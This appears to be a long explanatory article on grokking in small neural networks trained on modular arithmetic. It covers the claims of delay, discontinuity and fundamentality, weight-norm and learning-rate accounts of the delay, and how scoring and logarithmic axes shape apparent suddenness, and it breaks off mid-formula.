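# Discontinuity, delay and fundamentality in grokking, and whether they mark a qualitative change

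## What grokking is and the three claims made about it

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training in which a network fits its training examples, keeps doing badly on new examples for a long time, and then becomes good at the new ones, although its data and design have stayed the same. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), after seeing it in small networks that learned arithmetic and similar operations. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, they found it by accident when a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and the network meanwhile became accurate on problems outside its training data. The name comes from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" for an understanding so complete that the observer merges with the thing observed.

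People who train networks normally stop much earlier, when the error on new examples rises while the error on training examples keeps falling. This is overfitting, and practitioners expected little from further training. Grokking was therefore a surprise, and it led to a large literature. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) found 241 articles that cite the original paper and use the word "grokking" in their title or abstract. Many of these describe a sudden switch from memorizing to understanding. That description combines several claims that need different evidence.

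### The standard task

Grokking is usually studied on arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*, which works like a twelve-hour clock, where 11 + 2 = 1. With *p* = 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and a sum that passes 96 starts again from 0. Every pair of numbers has one correct answer, so the whole task is a table with *p* × *p* cells. The experimenter trains the model on a random selection of cells and tests it on the rest. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026), for example, used the primes 59, 97 and 113 and trained on 30% of the pairs, which for 113 is about 3,830 of the 12,769 cells.

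The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. The symbols don't indicate that 5 comes after 4, so the network has to learn any such order from the equations. Power and colleagues compare this task to solving a Sudoku.

Researchers use such a small and artificial problem mostly because the correct rule is known, so they can check whether a network has found it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives an example modulo 5. Suppose the training set holds 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that stores these three answers makes no errors on them but has no answer for 2 + 4. A network that adds modulo 5 also gets all three right, and it gives 1 for 2 + 4. Only performance on the test set can therefore distinguish the two. Since the test examples come from the same addition table as the training examples, a failure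 on them can't be explained by a different kind of problem.

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. For each pair, the network scores every possible answer, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Test accuracy is accuracy on the held-out pairs, and guessing yields about 1% when *p* is 97. Loss is a continuous measure of error, which in these tasks usually depends on how much probability the network gives to the correct answer. Training reduces the loss on the training set in many small steps, and one pass through that set is an epoch. Weight decay is an extra rule that shrinks all parameters a little at every step, so that large ones persist only if they keep the loss down. It is a common form of regularization, the general name for techniques that reduce overfitting.

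Plots of grokking usually put training steps on a logarithmic axis, so the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000 steps is as wide as the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000.

### What Power and colleagues found

The best-known run used division modulo 97. Dividing *x* by *y* here means finding the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *y* modulo 97. Since *y* cannot be 0, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, and half of them went into the training set. The network was a small transformer, the type behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters.

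Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Measured by test loss, the network got worse on unseen pairs from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then improved. According to the paper's text, improvement began after 1,000 times the steps needed for fitting. The round numbers in its figure caption suggest a multiple nearer 100 for the start of improvement, and 1,000 for near-perfect accuracy.

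For this run, Power and colleagues raised their usual limit of 100,000 training steps to 1 million and turned off weight decay, to emphasize how late the improvement can begin. They report that delays were typical only when the training set was close to the minimum size the network needed to generalize. With more data, the training and test curves followed each other more closely.

They measured the effect of dataset size on another operation, the composition of permutations of five objects (one reshuffling followed by another). With 25 to 30% of the table in the training set, a 1% decrease in training data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. The time to 99% training accuracy stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, so the delay grew because generalizing took longer. On some operations, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps. For example, it memorized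 its training set for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 but failed to generalize even with 95% of the table.

Weight decay had the largest effect of the interventions they tried on the permutation task. It more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. The evidence is mixed on whether grokking *requires* weight decay. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. None of the five runs without regularization grokked, and their test accuracy averaged about 31%. All five runs with weight decay grokked, after about 5,500 epochs on average. But the 2022 division run grokked without weight decay. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) prove for a much simpler model that grokking can happen without weight decay, and that too much of it can keep test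 accuracy from ever reaching the target. These results do not contradict each other, because the setups differ in network, task and amount of data, but they make weight decay a poor candidate for part of the definition of grokking.

### Delay, discontinuity and fundamentality

The definition of grokking is loose. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes it as "not strict" and adds that further characteristics have become attached to grokking in the literature. The claims made about grokking can be grouped under delay, discontinuity and fundamentality. Research on human insight has a somewhat similar list. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (2023) characterizes insights by suddenness, variable delay and selectivity (only some learners have them), and examines whether all three can occur together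 in one simple network. That list covers behaviour but not what changes inside the learner.

Delay is the claim that generalization comes long after fitting. Measuring it requires a threshold for each event. For instance, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) counts the epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% test accuracy. It would count against a delay in a given run if training and test accuracy rose together, as they tend to with large training sets, or if the gap disappeared under any other reasonable choice of thresholds. Bertolotti and Cazzola define grokking by the delay, and this is the least disputed of the three claims.

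Discontinuity is the claim that the improvement is a jump. Some authors mean only that the accuracy curve is steep. A rise that took as long as the wait before it would be evidence against this, and the division run comes close. Its flat stretch lasted about 100,000 steps and its rise up to 900,000, though a logarithmic axis makes the rise look short. Other authors mean a phase transition in the physicist's sense, a change that becomes sharper as the system grows. A steep curve in one network cannot establish this, and a change that stayed just as gradual in ever larger networks or tables would count against it. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) complains that researchers had paid considerable attention to the delay and very little to the suddenness. The two can vary separately, since a long wait may end in a slow climb.

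Fundamentality is the claim that the network changes how it computes its answers, by acquiring a new representation (the way it encodes its inputs internally) or a new algorithm rather than only adjusting the strength of what it already had. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trace generalization to structured representations that form during training. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, go further, describing the representations after grokking as "sharply distinct from those before the transition".

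Internal measurements would count against fundamentality if they showed that the representation producing the correct answers was already in place when the network fitted its training set, and only grew stronger during the long delay. The network would then have refined a computation it already had. Finding the same learning curve in a model that cannot change its representation is weaker evidence. It shows that the curve does not prove fundamentality, but leaves open what happened in the transformer.

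The claim also has stronger and weaker versions. In one strong version, one part of the network memorizes and another part later takes over. Transformers alternate between attention, which moves information between positions in the input, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026) tested an earlier prediction that the MLP blocks memorize first and attention takes over later. It found that attention already contributed more than the MLP blocks when the network first fitted its training set, and it found no later handoff. This is evidence against a change of module, but it is compatible with a change in how the network encodes the numbers, which the paper proposes instead.

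Much writing on grokking moves between these claims without additional evidence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats grokking as a discontinuity and also as "an internal reorganization event, not gradual refinement". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the late jump in generalization as a "sudden qualitative" increase, and then as a phase transition between memorizing and understanding. Philosophers have also taken up the strong reading, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the abrupt shift as difficult for deflationary views of these models to explain. These conclusions may be right, but a sudden late rise in accuracy would be expected whether the network had switched to a new algorithm or something had grown steadily until it was large enough to matter. Gning and Dohmatob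 point out more generally that fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are "distinct events", and that similar curves can have different causes.

### Where a change can be sudden

Calling grokking "sudden" is ambiguous, because the word may describe the plotted score, quantities inside the network, or the function the network computes.

The score is the easiest to misread, because accuracy only measures whether the top answer is right. In Zhao's example, a network's probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. If one wrong answer still has a slightly higher probability in each case, accuracy remains at zero. With a little more of the same smooth progress, accuracy can jump to 100% without a sudden change in the network.

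Internal quantities can drift during the whole flat stretch. They include the weight norm (the overall size of the parameters) and measures of how the network arranges its encodings of the numbers. Neel Nanda, who worked out the algorithm inside one such network, told Quanta Magazine, "It's possible for things that seem sudden to actually be gradual under the surface." An abrupt internal change could also take a long time to affect any answers.

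The function is the full table of answers, one for each pair. A single cell always flips at one moment, since its answer is either right or wrong. The whole table changes suddenly only if many cells flip at about the same time. Networks can also differ internally while computing the same function. Doubling every score that a network gives changes its internal numbers but none of its answers, and two networks can fill in the same table by different calculations.

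### What "qualitative change" means here

Whether a change is sudden is independent of whether it is qualitative, even in the physical systems from which the vocabulary comes. *Emergence* (2025) gives the example of boiling water, whose density changes abruptly. Liquid and gas are still not different in kind, because some paths of temperature and pressure lead from one to the other with no jump in any property. A change in kind can also be gradual. As iron cools through its critical temperature, it becomes a magnet, but its magnetization grows smoothly from zero.

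A qualitative change therefore means that the network starts computing its answers in a different way, as shown by evidence other than the shape of the test curve. This evidence can come from examining the parameters, comparing the network's internal activity before and after the change, or disabling part of the network and seeing which answers it then gets wrong.

In ordinary speech, going from 1% to 100% on unseen problems is a qualitative change. But that use of the word only redescribes the accuracy curve, which everyone already agrees about. The disagreement is over what produced the curve. A lookup table and the rule for addition are clearly different computations, so a network that went from one to the other would meet the definition. The case is harder to classify if the network had a faint form of the rule almost from the start, alongside the memorized answers, and the rule grew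 stronger during the delay while the memorized answers were lost.

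## How the delay is measured and what sets its length

Researchers usually measure the delay as the number of steps between training accuracy first reaching its threshold and test accuracy first reaching its own. Dividing the later step by the earlier one gives a ratio instead, such as the factor of 1,000 that Power and colleagues reported for their division run.

The ratio and the difference between the step at which a network fits its training data and the step at which it generalizes can rank the delays of two runs differently. A network that fits at step 100 and generalizes at step 10,000 has a ratio of 100 and a difference of 9,900 steps. One that fits at step 1,000 and generalizes at step 50,000 has a smaller ratio, 50, but a larger difference, 49,000 steps. The difference suits a theory about how long some process takes, while the ratio is closer to the gap a reader sees on a logarithmic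 axis.

The measured delay also depends on the accuracy threshold. In a hypothetical example, two runs both reach 95% training accuracy at step 800 and 99% at step 1,000. Both reach 95% test accuracy at step 20,000, but run A reaches 99% at step 21,000 and run B not until step 60,000.

| Threshold for both accuracies | Run | Difference in steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | A and B | 19,200 | 25 |
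| 99% | A | 20,000 | 21 |
| 99% | B | 59,000 | 60 |

Moving the threshold from 95% to 99% triples the delay in run B. In run A, the delay rises slightly when measured as a difference and falls when measured as a ratio. The two runs passed 95% at the same times and differ only in the last part of the climb. A strict test threshold counts a slow climb as part of the delay, so the steepness of the curve affects a number that should measure waiting time. Published delays use different thresholds, so they can't be compared directly. If a run has not generalized when the experimenter stops it, only a minimum for its delay is known.

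### The weight-norm account

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain the length of the delay by the weight norm. They fix the norm, minimize the training loss while rescaling the weights to that norm after every step, and record the final training and test losses. Repeating this for many norms gives a curve of each loss against the norm. Training loss is high when the weights are too small to fit the examples, falls as the norm grows, and then stays near zero however large the weights become, so its curve looks like an L. Test loss also falls at first but rises again when the weights get large, so its curve looks like a U.

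A network whose weight norm is larger than the norm at the U's lowest point can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. A network that starts with large weights begins in this region. It soon reaches a nearby set of weights that fits the training set. The training loss is then almost zero, and its gradient barely changes the weights. Weight decay continues to shrink them slowly until they reach the norm at which test loss is low.

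If weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction *g* at each step, their norm takes about ln(*w*₀/*w*₁)/*g* steps to fall from *w*₀ to *w*₁. Halving the norm takes about 690 steps at 0.1% per step and about 6,900 at 0.01%. Decay hardly affects the time needed to fit the training data, so weaker decay means a longer delay. Without decay or anything else that shrinks the weights, the model never generalizes.

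Liu and colleagues first tested this on a toy problem, in which a small student network learns to imitate a teacher network of the same design from 100 examples. With initial weights at twice the usual scale, the student failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late with weak decay, and generalized early with strong decay. At half the usual scale, it generalized fast in all three cases. Weight decay did not affect the time to 95% training accuracy, but the time to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. The same relation held for a transformer on modular addition, across a roughly hundredfold range of weight decay.

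The account also implies that grokking can be produced where it doesn't normally occur, by starting with oversized weights and little training data. With plenty of data, the training and test loss curves have much the same shape, so there is no region where one loss is low and the other high. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the training set was cut from 60,000 images to 1,000 and the initial weights were enlarged. The network fitted the images quickly, and test accuracy rose much later. On film reviews from IMDb, a network with six times the usual initial weights fitted 1,000 reviews within about 100 steps but began to generalize only around step 1,000, and the rise was less sharp. For a network that predicts a property of small molecules, tripling the initial weights led to a steep drop in test loss near step 10,000. With initial weights at the standard scale, none of the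 three tasks showed grokking.

The molecule result supports the theory less than it seems to, because that run had no weight decay. Something else must have moved the network towards good weights, and the paper can only infer that training itself tends to do this. The digit experiments also suggest such a tendency, since with very weak decay the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts.

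Oversized starting weights also can't explain why arithmetic produces grokking at the ordinary scale. Liu and colleagues answer that a network with arbitrary encodings of the numbers needs larger weights than one with orderly encodings, because it has to sort about *p*² separate pairs rather than about *p* cases. A weight norm that suits arbitrary encodings is therefore too large for orderly ones. In a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, they saw the norm rise during memorization and then fall below its starting value as the network generalized. In their theory, the norm explains the delay, and representation learning, the change from arbitrary to orderly encodings, explains why test accuracy rises all the way from chance to perfect. On the digits, a better encoding adds only the last few percentage points of test accuracy.

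The same reasoning suggests that keeping the norm small would remove the delay. When this transformer was started at 0.8 times its usual norm and held there throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

### From a proportionality to a forecast

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turn this kind of formula into a forecast in training steps. A first-passage time is the time at which a changing quantity first crosses a given level. Here the quantity is *V*, the square of the weight norm. The forecast is for networks that train with AdamW, a standard optimizer that adapts the size of each parameter's step to its recent gradients and applies weight decay separately. The law is:

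delay ≈ ln(*V*₀ / *V*₁) / (2κηλ)

The delay is the number of steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy. *V*₀ is the value of *V* when the network has just fitted its training set, and *V*₁ is its value when test accuracy rises. The learning rate η sets the size of each training step and λ is the weight decay, so decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ per step. The factor of 2 comes from using the squared norm. κ is a measured correction for AdamW, under which *V* falls about a quarter as fast as the theory for plain gradient descent predicts. When κ is 1, the formula is the same as the one in *Omnigrok*, written with different symbols.

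Truong and colleagues set κ = 0.252 and *V*₁ = 2,501 from runs at a single setting and kept both fixed afterwards. There, *V*₀ was about 11,900, the learning rate 0.001 and the weight decay 1, which gives a delay of about 3,100 steps. Halving the weight decay would double the delay if *V*₀ stayed the same.

The law's forecasts were off by an average of 17.7% on 26 held-out runs with other learning rates and weight decays, whose delays spanned a factor of 41. That is about as accurate as a forecast can be, because repeated runs at the same setting differ by about 20%. The average error was 23.3% over a wider set of 46 runs, which included another architecture and other moduli, and 67% for the runs with *p* = 53. The law can't forecast the delay until the network has fit its training set, because *V*₀ is measured from the run itself. The value of κ differs by about a factor of two between architectures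 and has not yet been derived from the optimizer's settings.

As the weights shrink during the delay, the proportions between them must also change, because multiplying them all by the same factor leaves the network's top-scoring answers more or less the same. The paper therefore adds a second condition that the weights, pictured together as a single arrow, must turn roughly 47 degrees from their direction at the time of fitting.

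One experiment tested whether the weight norm had to shrink for grokking to occur, by intervening when the network fit its training data. All three runs left alone grokked. None of the three runs with the norm frozen did, nor did any of the three with weight decay turned off. In these six runs, the weight vector turned by only about 10 to 13 degrees.

### Holding the norm in place

The frozen networks might have generalized eventually. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by holding the norm at several levels and training for longer. Their main experiments used a small network without attention on addition modulo 59. In ordinary runs, this network generalized when its norm had fallen to about 55. That value looked like a threshold because it changed by only 1 to 2% when they varied the amount of training data.

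They then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same training pairs. Once the network had memorized the pairs, they rescaled its weights after every step, to keep the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of the usual value. The networks generalized at every level, so this norm was no threshold in the strict sense. What changed was the time. At ρ = 0.85, the median network reached 90% test accuracy after 1,492 steps. It took 4,077 steps at ρ = 1, 13,426 at ρ = 1.15 and 27,925 at ρ = 1.30. Up to ρ = 1.15, the times fit the law

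*T* ∝ e^(αρ)

where *T* is the number of steps to 90% test accuracy, counted from the start of training, and α is about 7.5. Raising the held norm by a tenth of its usual value thus roughly doubles the time.

Two controls suggest that the rescaling procedure itself was not responsible for the effect. Holding the norm at ρ = 1 uses the same rescaling at every step but caused no extra delay. Rescaling the weights once and then continuing training also had little effect, because the norm drifted back. The norm also drifted back in networks that only started with small weights, and these generalized on the ordinary schedule. On arithmetic, then, the remedy in *Omnigrok* probably removed the delay more by holding the norm fixed than by starting with small weights.

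With one shared value of α, the law accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of *T* across four moduli from 41 to 71. That figure measures how well the law fits the data it was fitted to, not how well it predicts held-out runs. The closest thing to a held-out test is the result at ρ = 1.30, which was outside the fitted range. The law overestimated *T* there, predicting about 100,000 steps for *p* = 41 when the networks needed about 39,000.

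The law also depends on the architecture. In a one-layer attention model, α was about 15, so the same increase in the norm lengthened the delay far more. That model lacked layer normalization, which rescales activations and so cancels much of the effect of weight size. When Truong and colleagues restored it, holding the norm of any one group of weights had only a weak effect. The law also did not fully carry over to sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on a few of many input bits. There, weaker weight decay would do everything that holding the norm high did.

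The logarithmic and exponential laws don't conflict, because they describe different cases. The logarithmic law describes how long a norm takes to fall to the usual level when nothing stops it, and the exponential law describes how long generalization takes when the norm can't fall.

The two papers interpret the frozen runs differently. The first-passage paper treats the fall in the norm as necessary for grokking, while the clamping paper treats "prevention" as a delay longer than the experiment. In the clamping paper, no network at ρ = 1.30 had generalized by step 20,000, but most had by step 30,000. However, the clamp experiments stopped at 1.3 times the usual norm, while the frozen networks had a norm of about 109, more than twice the 50 or so at which ordinary runs generalized. If the delay keeps growing with the norm at roughly the measured rate, no practical experiment could tell a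 very long delay from a permanent failure at that norm. Truong and colleagues leave open whether some norm is high enough to rule grokking out. Both papers are preprints, and their authors overlap, so neither is an independent check on the other.

### Weight size or step size

Both laws treat the norm as a cause. A rival account reverses the order: the network first finds a more efficient computation, which competes with the memorizing one, and weight decay can then shrink the weights without harming accuracy. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), who came to the question by studying networks whose data change during training, report "some truth in both perspectives" in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*.

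They propose that the driving quantity is the effective learning rate, meaning the size of a training step relative to the size of the weights. A step of a given size changes the direction of a small weight vector more than that of a large one. Shrinking the weights and raising the learning rate should therefore both speed up change in what the network represents, and an experimenter who tracks only the weight norm could mistake one for the other.

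Lyle and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20% of the addition table modulo 117, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They let the norm of the weights change freely in one set of runs, and in the other they periodically rescaled the weights to keep the norm near its starting value. Without rescaling, the networks needed strong weight decay to generalize quickly and reliably. With rescaling, they generalized quickly and reliably without any lasting fall in the norm, which counts against the view that the weights must become small before a network can generalize.

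Then they added layer normalization, and the held-norm networks failed completely. According to the paper, this made the inputs to attention so large that the attention patterns became hard to adjust, and the held-norm networks could not shrink the weights responsible. Applying weight decay to the scale factors of the normalization layers solved the problem. In this architecture, the size of certain weights did matter, regardless of the effective learning rate.

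With that fix in place, they could control when grokking happened. They trained networks at a learning rate too low for generalization, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps, and then raised it. An increase to 0.01 caused grokking even that late, but an increase to 0.001 did not.

The effective learning rate doesn't fully explain the delay either. In the clamp experiments, raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.30 lowered it by only about a third, but the time to generalize grew 19-fold. Raising the learning rate itself eightfold shortened that time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm. Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm matters most where it also sets the scale of the network's outputs, as it does without layer normalization. The best reading of the evidence so far seems to be that the norm can affect the delay in more than one way, depending on the architecture.

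### Removing the delay by changing the network

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the architecture before training. The main target was the residual stream, the running vector that each part of a transformer reads from and adds to. Yildirim rescaled this vector to length 1 at every stage, so it could carry information only in its direction, and also limited the output scores. The aim was to remove a freedom that helps a network memorize but that modular arithmetic does not require.

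On addition modulo 113, the standard transformer with layer normalization took an average of 54,160 epochs to generalize over ten random seeds. The restricted one took about 2,400, with or without weight decay. On multiplication, the average time to 95% test accuracy fell from about 28,000 epochs to about 2,200. These figures measure time to generalization, not the gap between training and test accuracy reaching a threshold. The claim that the delay disappeared rather than shrank therefore rests on the plotted curves, in which training and test accuracy rise together from the start. The standard network was also slow partly because of its low learning rate. A rate six times higher cut its time to 7,800 epochs with the same architecture, though the restricted network was still several times faster.

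A second intervention forced attention to give equal weight to all three input symbols (the two numbers and the equals sign) and left the residual stream unchanged. Addition does not need more selective attention, because the order of the numbers does not affect their sum. With this change, the standard network reached 100% test accuracy on all ten seeds without a long plateau. This comparison is less well controlled, because these runs also used a different β₂, an AdamW setting that controls how far back the optimizer averages squared gradients.

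### Does the delay belong to the solution?

If a network can reach the same solution without the delay, then the delay comes from the training setup, and the solution doesn't require it. But perfect test accuracy with and without the delay doesn't establish that the solutions are the same. Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the delay on modular addition without checking how the resulting network worked, so their experiment can't show whether the solution requires the delay.

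Yildirim checked whether the standard and restricted networks learned the same kind of solution. Earlier studies had found that transformers solve modular addition by combining periodic waves of a few frequencies. When Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in each network's output, accuracy was still 99.98% in the standard network and 99.96% in the restricted one, so both relied on this kind of solution. Some networks implemented it more cleanly than others. The best-fitting frequency explained up to 54% of the variation in the standard network's MLP activations, compared with up to about 63% in the restricted network without weight decay and at most 29% with it. A network can therefore learn a wave-based solution to modular addition without a long period of memorization first.

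Yildirim knew what the solution looked like and chose a geometry to suit it, so perhaps the restricted network skipped the search because the experimenter had done part of it. This is a fair description, but it attributes the delay to the search for the solution rather than to the solution itself.

The same restriction had the opposite effect on the composition of permutations of five objects, where order matters and the known solutions have a different structure. Standard networks generalized on eight of ten seeds, after about 40,000 epochs on average. The restricted networks memorized their training set, but none generalized within 100,000 epochs. So the delay depends on how well a network's architecture and starting weights suit the solution that the task requires, not on the setup alone. *Omnigrok* implies the same, since the delay it reports grows with the gap between the norm at which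 a network memorizes and the norm at which it can generalize.

The length of the delay is not evidence for or against fundamentality. A network that reaches the wave-based solution in 2,400 epochs has learned a new algorithm just as much as one that takes 54,000. Lyle and colleagues could prolong the delay by hundreds of thousands of steps just by keeping the learning rate low, and even linear models can show a delay, though they have no new representation to learn.

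## How suddenness is measured

Training changes a network in finite steps, so "discontinuous" can only mean that a learning curve is steep relative to some scale. A rise in test accuracy that takes 1,000 steps is abrupt compared with a wait of 100,000 steps, but slow compared with the 200 steps in which a network might have fitted its training set. Accuracy also changes in finite increments. Power and colleagues had 4,656 test pairs in their division run, so each pair that flipped from wrong to right added about 0.02 percentage points. A plot's scale for either time or performance can make a gradual change look like a jump.

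### The time axis

Power and colleagues give times that split the division run into three stretches. How much of the plot each stretch fills depends on the axis's scale.

| Stretch | Steps | Share of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000,000 | Share of a linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the training set | 1 to 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Waiting | 1,000 to 100,000 | 33% | 9.9% |
| Test accuracy rising | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 17% | 90% |

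The rise spans only a factor of ten on the logarithmic axis, but it took about 900,000 steps, nine times as long as all the training before it.

The delay is still visible on a linear axis. Training accuracy reaches the top within the first thousandth of the plot's width, and test accuracy stays near chance for about a hundred times as long. But the rise in test accuracy no longer looks like a jump, because it spans nine tenths of the plot. The published times are round numbers and the 900,000 steps cover the whole rise, so part of it may still have been steep, with a slow approach to perfect accuracy afterwards.

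A logarithmic time axis makes late changes look steeper, because the plotted slope is proportional to the ordinary slope multiplied by the time at which it occurs. A climb of 10,000 steps that begins at step 10,000 covers 0.3 of a decade, while the same climb beginning at step 1,000,000 covers 0.004 of a decade and looks vertical. Grokking is late by definition, so the usual logarithmic plot exaggerates its suddenness, more so when the delay is longer.

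Some theoretical results have the same ambiguity. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) analyzes a simple network trained with random noise in its labels. For a small learning rate η, the network is still at a solution that generalizes badly after about 1/η^1.9 steps, and at a good one after about 1/η² steps, leaving out a constant factor. With η = 0.001, those times are roughly 500,000 and 1,000,000 steps, which are close together only on a logarithmic axis. The paper's main results, for training with weight decay, describe a sharper change, which happens between (1 − *c*) and (1 + *c*) times a long waiting time, where *c* is small. If *c* is 0.05, the change takes a tenth of the waiting time, so it looks steep on a linear axis too. A long delay can therefore end in a rise that is steep on both linear and logarithmic axes, though the division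 run is not a clear example.

The number of optimizer steps is also only one way to measure progress through training. If the steps became longer at some point, a steady change in the network would look abrupt when plotted against the number of steps. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) checked for this in a language model trained to fill in hidden words, whose loss dropped suddenly. It replotted the loss against the size of the weights, their distance from their starting values, and the length of the path they had travelled. The drop was still abrupt in all three plots. The same check would be useful for grokking, because shrinking weights raise the effective learning rate during the delay.

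### The score

Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that small language models lack and that appear abruptly and unpredictably in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. The paper made this argument prominent, though it concerned larger models rather than longer training.

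Suppose a model's probability *q* of getting a digit right increases smoothly with its size. A five-digit answer counts as correct only if all five digits are right, which happens with probability *q*⁵ if the errors are independent. As *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong digits falls in equal steps from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in models of the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition. Accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. A larger test set also showed that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match with the target text, and the other gave credit only if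 the correct option had the highest probability. For the LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps deliberately by changing the metric. As they made small image networks larger, the error in the reproduced pictures fell steadily. But when they counted a picture as reproduced only if its error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

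Later work has limited the argument without refuting it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored language models on two multiple-choice exams at intermediate points in their training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level, so continuous metrics did not remove this threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on the random seed, which sets a run's starting weights and other chance elements. On some tasks, runs with different seeds split into a group that does well and a group that does badly. Increasing the model's size gradually changes the chance that a run does well, but a researcher who trains only one model per size may see a sudden breakthrough. They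 found this under continuous loss metrics too. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not others.

Another objection is that the thresholded score may be the one that matters. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares emergence to an athlete whose jump height grows smoothly with training while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many reasoning tasks resemble the hurdle, because one wrong step can make the whole answer wrong. Before a model has solved a task, researchers may not know how to divide it into parts that improve smoothly, and a smooth metric found afterwards would not have helped them predict the jump. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* also treats this difficulty of prediction as one of the main reasons to take emergence seriously.

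### What carries over to training time

An answer in modular arithmetic is usually a single symbol, so the argument that several digits must all be right does not apply. The other threshold still applies, because a pair counts as correct only when the right answer has the highest score. This threshold produces a steep curve only if many pairs cross it at about the same time.

A network's test accuracy can jump even if the network improves at the same slow pace throughout. A pair's margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer, and accuracy is the share of test pairs with a positive margin. If these margins form a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and their average rises at a constant speed *v*, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% in about 2.6σ/*v* steps. Accuracy can therefore rise steeply either because the network changes fast or because the test pairs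 have similar margins. Similar margins are plausible for modular addition, where one rule covers every pair.

However, grokking does not always come with the steady improvement that this explanation assumes. In the division run, test loss rose during the wait and began to fall at about the time accuracy began to rise. Some other quantity might still have improved steadily.

Loss can also be misleading, because it has no upper limit. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Guessing evenly among 97 answers produces a loss of about 4.6, while giving the correct answer a probability of one in a billion produces a loss of about 21. Some confidently wrong answers can therefore raise the average loss while the network improves on other pairs.

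Accuracy also hides changes on the training set. In one run from *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), training accuracy reached 100% around epoch 1,000. Training loss then fell from roughly 0.002 to 0.0002 by the time test accuracy approached 99%, so the network was still learning from its training examples after its accuracy on them had stopped rising.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* repeats an earlier observation that grokking often looks striking because of the metric and that plots of loss are less remarkable. But loss can also fall suddenly. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on addition modulo 10. Test loss stayed at about 2.30, the value for guessing among ten answers, for several hundred epochs and then fell sharply. Training accuracy was never far ahead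 of test accuracy, so the improvement was sudden but there was little delay between learning the training data and generalizing. Windows on Theory describes a similar result for parity, which means deciding whether certain bits in a string contain an odd number of ones. Both the error rate and the loss fell abruptly, although the weights on the relevant bits had been growing more gradually.

Measuring loss instead of accuracy is a useful test, but neither result is conclusive. If loss falls smoothly, the steep rise in accuracy came at least partly from accuracy's threshold. Even if loss also drops sharply, something inside the network may have changed gradually. A smooth internal quantity is grounds for dismissing the jump only if it contributes to the correct answers, since the number of completed training steps also grows smoothly before every jump.

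### A number for sharpness

*Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* replaces the visual impression of suddenness with numbers. It fits the same kind of S-shaped curve to training accuracy and to test accuracy:

A(t) = a · Erf(s(t − τ)) + b

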